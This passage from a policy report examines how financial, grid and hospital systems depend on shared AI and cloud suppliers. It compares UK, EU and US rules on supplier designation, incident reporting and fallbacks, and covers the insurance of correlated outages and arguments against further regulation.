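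None of the nine is chiefly an AI developer. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has met only the cloud part of that request. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote that an AI supplier could be designated if its failure threatened financial stability, but that firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk.

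The Treasury can reasonably defend waiting. Most British firms still leave decisions to people, so losing a model might be expensive without threatening the financial system. But firms expect this to change. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents to the Bank of England's survey rate critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and that 63% expect to do so within one to three years. The Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* finds that frontier AI is already linking financial firms more closely through common technologies and suppliers.

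### How much of the problem these rules address

European firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or about 0.18 per firm, and around a third had cross-border effects. National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* lists system failures and external events, including supplier failures, as the main causes. Only 10% concerned cybersecurity.

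The European Central Bank attributes about a fifth of major cyber incidents at euro-zone banks to outside suppliers (CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks*, 2026). Sweden's financial regulator linked 48.7% of the serious IT incidents reported since April 2025 to outside suppliers, according to Realtid's *FI*. The two regulators count different incidents at different kinds of firm, which may explain much of the gap.

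The Swedish data also suggest that direct supervision could focus on a small share of suppliers. Most of the thousands of suppliers serve only a few firms, while about one in ten has at least 50 contracts across more than 20 firms.

It is too early to tell whether supervision prevents outages. Google Cloud failed for several hours in October 2026 and Microsoft for 24 hours in November, about a year after the EU put both on its list. But inspections began only in 2026, with about 30 supervisors for 19 companies, and nobody can know how many failures there would have been without the inspections.

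### A sound model and a service that survives

Most rules written for AI concern the quality of the model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. British regulators expect banks to validate the models they use, including AI models, under principles from 2023. A bank and its model's developer could follow all of these rules, and the bank could still be unable to process loans if the model's host lost power.

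Since March 2025, operational-resilience rules have required British financial firms to be able to keep their important services within their impact tolerances, whatever causes the disruption. A firm could meet these rules with a mediocre model and a good fallback, so a customer also needs rules on model quality.

Customers can more easily check compliance with the second kind. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying their model-risk principles to models from outside suppliers, which is unsurprising when they can't look inside them. But any bank can switch a model off for a day and see what stops. Only a regulator can arrange an exercise to see what would happen if every bank lost the same model on the same day. Breeden wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its operational tests, though she did not describe any.

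The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (July 2026) comes closest to joining the two approaches. It covers the AI Act and DORA together and advises firms to make sure that backups "are not exposed to the same risks as primary systems", which is the condition for a low b in the beta-factor model. But the advice is in a list of examples that creates no new requirements, and another item on the list works against it by advising firms to aim to automate security patches in all environments, including backup systems. A faulty patch that reached primary and backup systems at once would repeat the CrowdStrike failure, so the agencies' accompanying advice on testing and rollback matters a great deal.

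### Small models in important places

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object that the Act ties systemic risk too closely to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training computation indicates how powerful a model may be, but has little to do with how many services would stop without it.

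Engineers estimate training computation as about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. If the makers of control-room software in several countries built their alarm filters on that model, a flaw in it could affect many grids at once, but its developer would have none of the strictest duties.

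EU law offers three answers to this objection. First, the European Commission can designate a model below the AI Act's threshold, taking into account, among other things, whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That would help with a popular chatbot, but Europe has fewer than 10,000 grid operators, and nobody registers to use a downloaded open-weight model. Second, the Act has a separate "high-risk" category for AI of any size that serves as a safety component in electricity or water supply, but the main duties for that category do not apply yet. Third, DORA requires banks to classify every technology component by how critical it is. The European Supervisory Authorities stress that these rules are technology-neutral and want AI components in the inventory. DORA is the best of the three answers, but it covers only finance.

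### American rules and the power to exclude

American law mostly regulates the customer, one sector at a time. Power companies must meet NERC's standards, and hospitals must have emergency plans for protecting electronic patient records. Banking comes closest to the European approach. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine companies that do work for banks, and Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2019. In principle, bank regulators could therefore examine an AI developer's work for banks, but not its work for hospitals or the grid.

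The government can also exclude a supplier altogether, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, with conflicting results in court. This form of decoupling reaches the shared supplier, but it cuts off all the affected customers at once, without requiring any of them to have a fallback first. It can also be expensive. Congress at first provided $1.9 billion for small telecom carriers to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but the approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and Congress did not cover the difference until December 2024. Replacing a model should cost less than replacing radio masts, but the cost would again come after the exclusion order.

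ARI (2026) proposes the gentler measure of designating the AI sector as critical infrastructure. It argues that no single company can defend against weaknesses that span many companies, and calls for information sharing, closer public-private coordination and more security research. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) supports the premise that the sector is critical, calling continuity of computing a national security priority because federal agencies are building AI into their decisions.

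Such a designation would reach developers and hosts in every sector, but would not by itself oblige them to do anything. The 2017 designation of election systems gave local officials federal help and a way to share warnings, but no binding standards. The president can make the designation without a new law, because presidential directives set the list of sectors.

Congress has found it harder to impose binding duties. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a provision to identify the most systemically important companies and require more of them, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill after banks and other industries objected. Congress passed a law the same year requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the regulation that puts the law into effect.

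### Who has to warn the customer

Most of the new reporting duties on AI developers concern catastrophes, and the reports go to governments.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Warning to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developer to the Commission's AI Office | Deaths, serious harm, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None required |
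| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Developer to the state's emergency office | Harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or theft of weights that causes injury | None required |
| EU's NIS2 directive on network security | Cloud and data-centre companies to national authorities | Significant incidents, such as a cloud service being down for more than 30 minutes | Where appropriate |
| DORA | Bank to its regulator | Major technology incidents | Through the contract |
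| UK critical third parties regime | Designated supplier to the regulators | Major incidents in systemic services | Required |
| US banking rule of 2021 | Bank to its regulator | Serious computer-security incidents | Required if services are likely to suffer for four hours or more |

The reporting deadlines also differ. The code of practice that most leading developers signed under the AI Act allows two days for a first report on disrupted infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. None of these rules would have covered a 14-hour outage, because the damage was reversible and the outage was not a catastrophe.

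A bank will therefore usually hear about a failing model from its supplier, but a grid engineer may not. In Europe, the grid operator might get a warning from the host under NIS2. In the United States, one NERC standard requires utilities to plan for supplier warnings when they buy control systems, but it may not cover an assistant that only advises engineers. DORA requires designated suppliers to tell their financial customers about their designation, as Advisera's *Article 31* sets out, but this requirement doesn't cover customers in other sectors.

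The American rule for banks is perhaps the easiest of these to copy. It has a clear trigger, a disruption of four hours or more, and the supplier must notify the people who have to start a fallback. It covers suppliers to banks even if no regulator has designated them. An AI developer could meet a similar duty to hospitals and utilities with an email and a phone call, if it knew which ones it supplied.

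### Why a shared failure is hard to insure

Insurers could do some of what public rules are meant to achieve by charging more to customers with weak fallbacks. But they struggle to price a single failure that hits every client at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. It should expect to pay $100 million a year, or $10,000 per client. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed about $127 million in one year in 200. If they all come from one shared developer, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. To survive that year, it needs nearly $10 billion in reserve. If investors want 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium rises to about $109,000 per client, although the expected loss is still $10,000.

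Few clients would pay that, so insurers limit or exclude such losses. Parametrix, the cloud-outage insurer, estimated that insurers would cover only 10–20% of the largest American companies' direct losses from the CrowdStrike failure. In November 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a fault that caused thousands of losses at once. The exclusion that Trout and colleagues recommend for failures of model providers would likewise keep insurers solvent and leave the shared risk with customers.

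The US government has shared insurers' losses from terrorism since 2002, after insurers withdrew cover following the September 11 attacks. A similar scheme for AI would make cover affordable, but a hospital with cheap cover would have less reason to pay for a second host. The government could require a tested fallback as a condition of cover, which would make the scheme a form of regulation.

### The case against more rules

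Compliance is costly, and each new contract term costs a small supplier more per customer than it costs Amazon. Firms also don't always manage to comply. In May 2026, more than a year after DORA took effect, Sweden's regulator found that many financial firms did not meet DORA's requirements.

Rules could strengthen the companies that many already depend on. Buyers may see a place on a regulator's list as a seal of approval, which might be one reason AI companies are interested in joining the European list. British officials have tried to prevent this by barring designated suppliers from implying that regulators endorse them. There is also an argument for large suppliers. The European Central Bank notes that they often have early access to the most capable AI models for cyber defence and the staff to use them, though it worries that most are outside the EU.

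Deadlines for installing security patches can also do harm. Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested that regulators might eventually impose them on companies. Faster patching closes flaws that attackers are finding with AI, but the NSA's outage in November shows that hurried repairs can cause outages. If thousands of banks had to install the same patch in the same week, a faulty one could take many of them down at once.

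Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an American industry group, wants a "social contract" that would improve security in privately owned infrastructure while keeping a market-based economy. His own evidence only partly supports this. Separate reviews of five sectors all found that AI adoption was moving faster than governance, even in the most capable organisations. One could conclude that companies left alone will not keep up, or that rule-writers cannot keep up either.

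Rules also need not slow adoption. In the Bank's survey, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on their use of outside AI, and 34% named the lack of transparency. Some firms are evidently holding back because they can't tell what they would be relying on. Requiring suppliers to disclose their hosts and report their failures might speed those firms up, though requiring every firm to audit every model would probably slow them down.

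Pendleton and colleagues think that delay is the bigger danger. Their agenda, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December 2026, takes established practices for introducing risky technology and applies them to AI in critical infrastructure. They address it to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations, so it could reach every sector, but it is not binding. Their main comparison is with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in, and they argue that the money now pouring into AI could pay for resilience.

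The point about workers is the strongest, because lost skills and staff are hard to rebuild. The comparison with the internet also shows a risk in writing rules early. Engineers in the 1990s did not know which attacks would come, and rules from that time might have protected utilities against the wrong ones. This is a good reason to begin with duties that don't depend on predicting the technology. For example, a utility can test whether it can run for a day without its AI supplier, whatever model the supplier uses, and learn something from each test.
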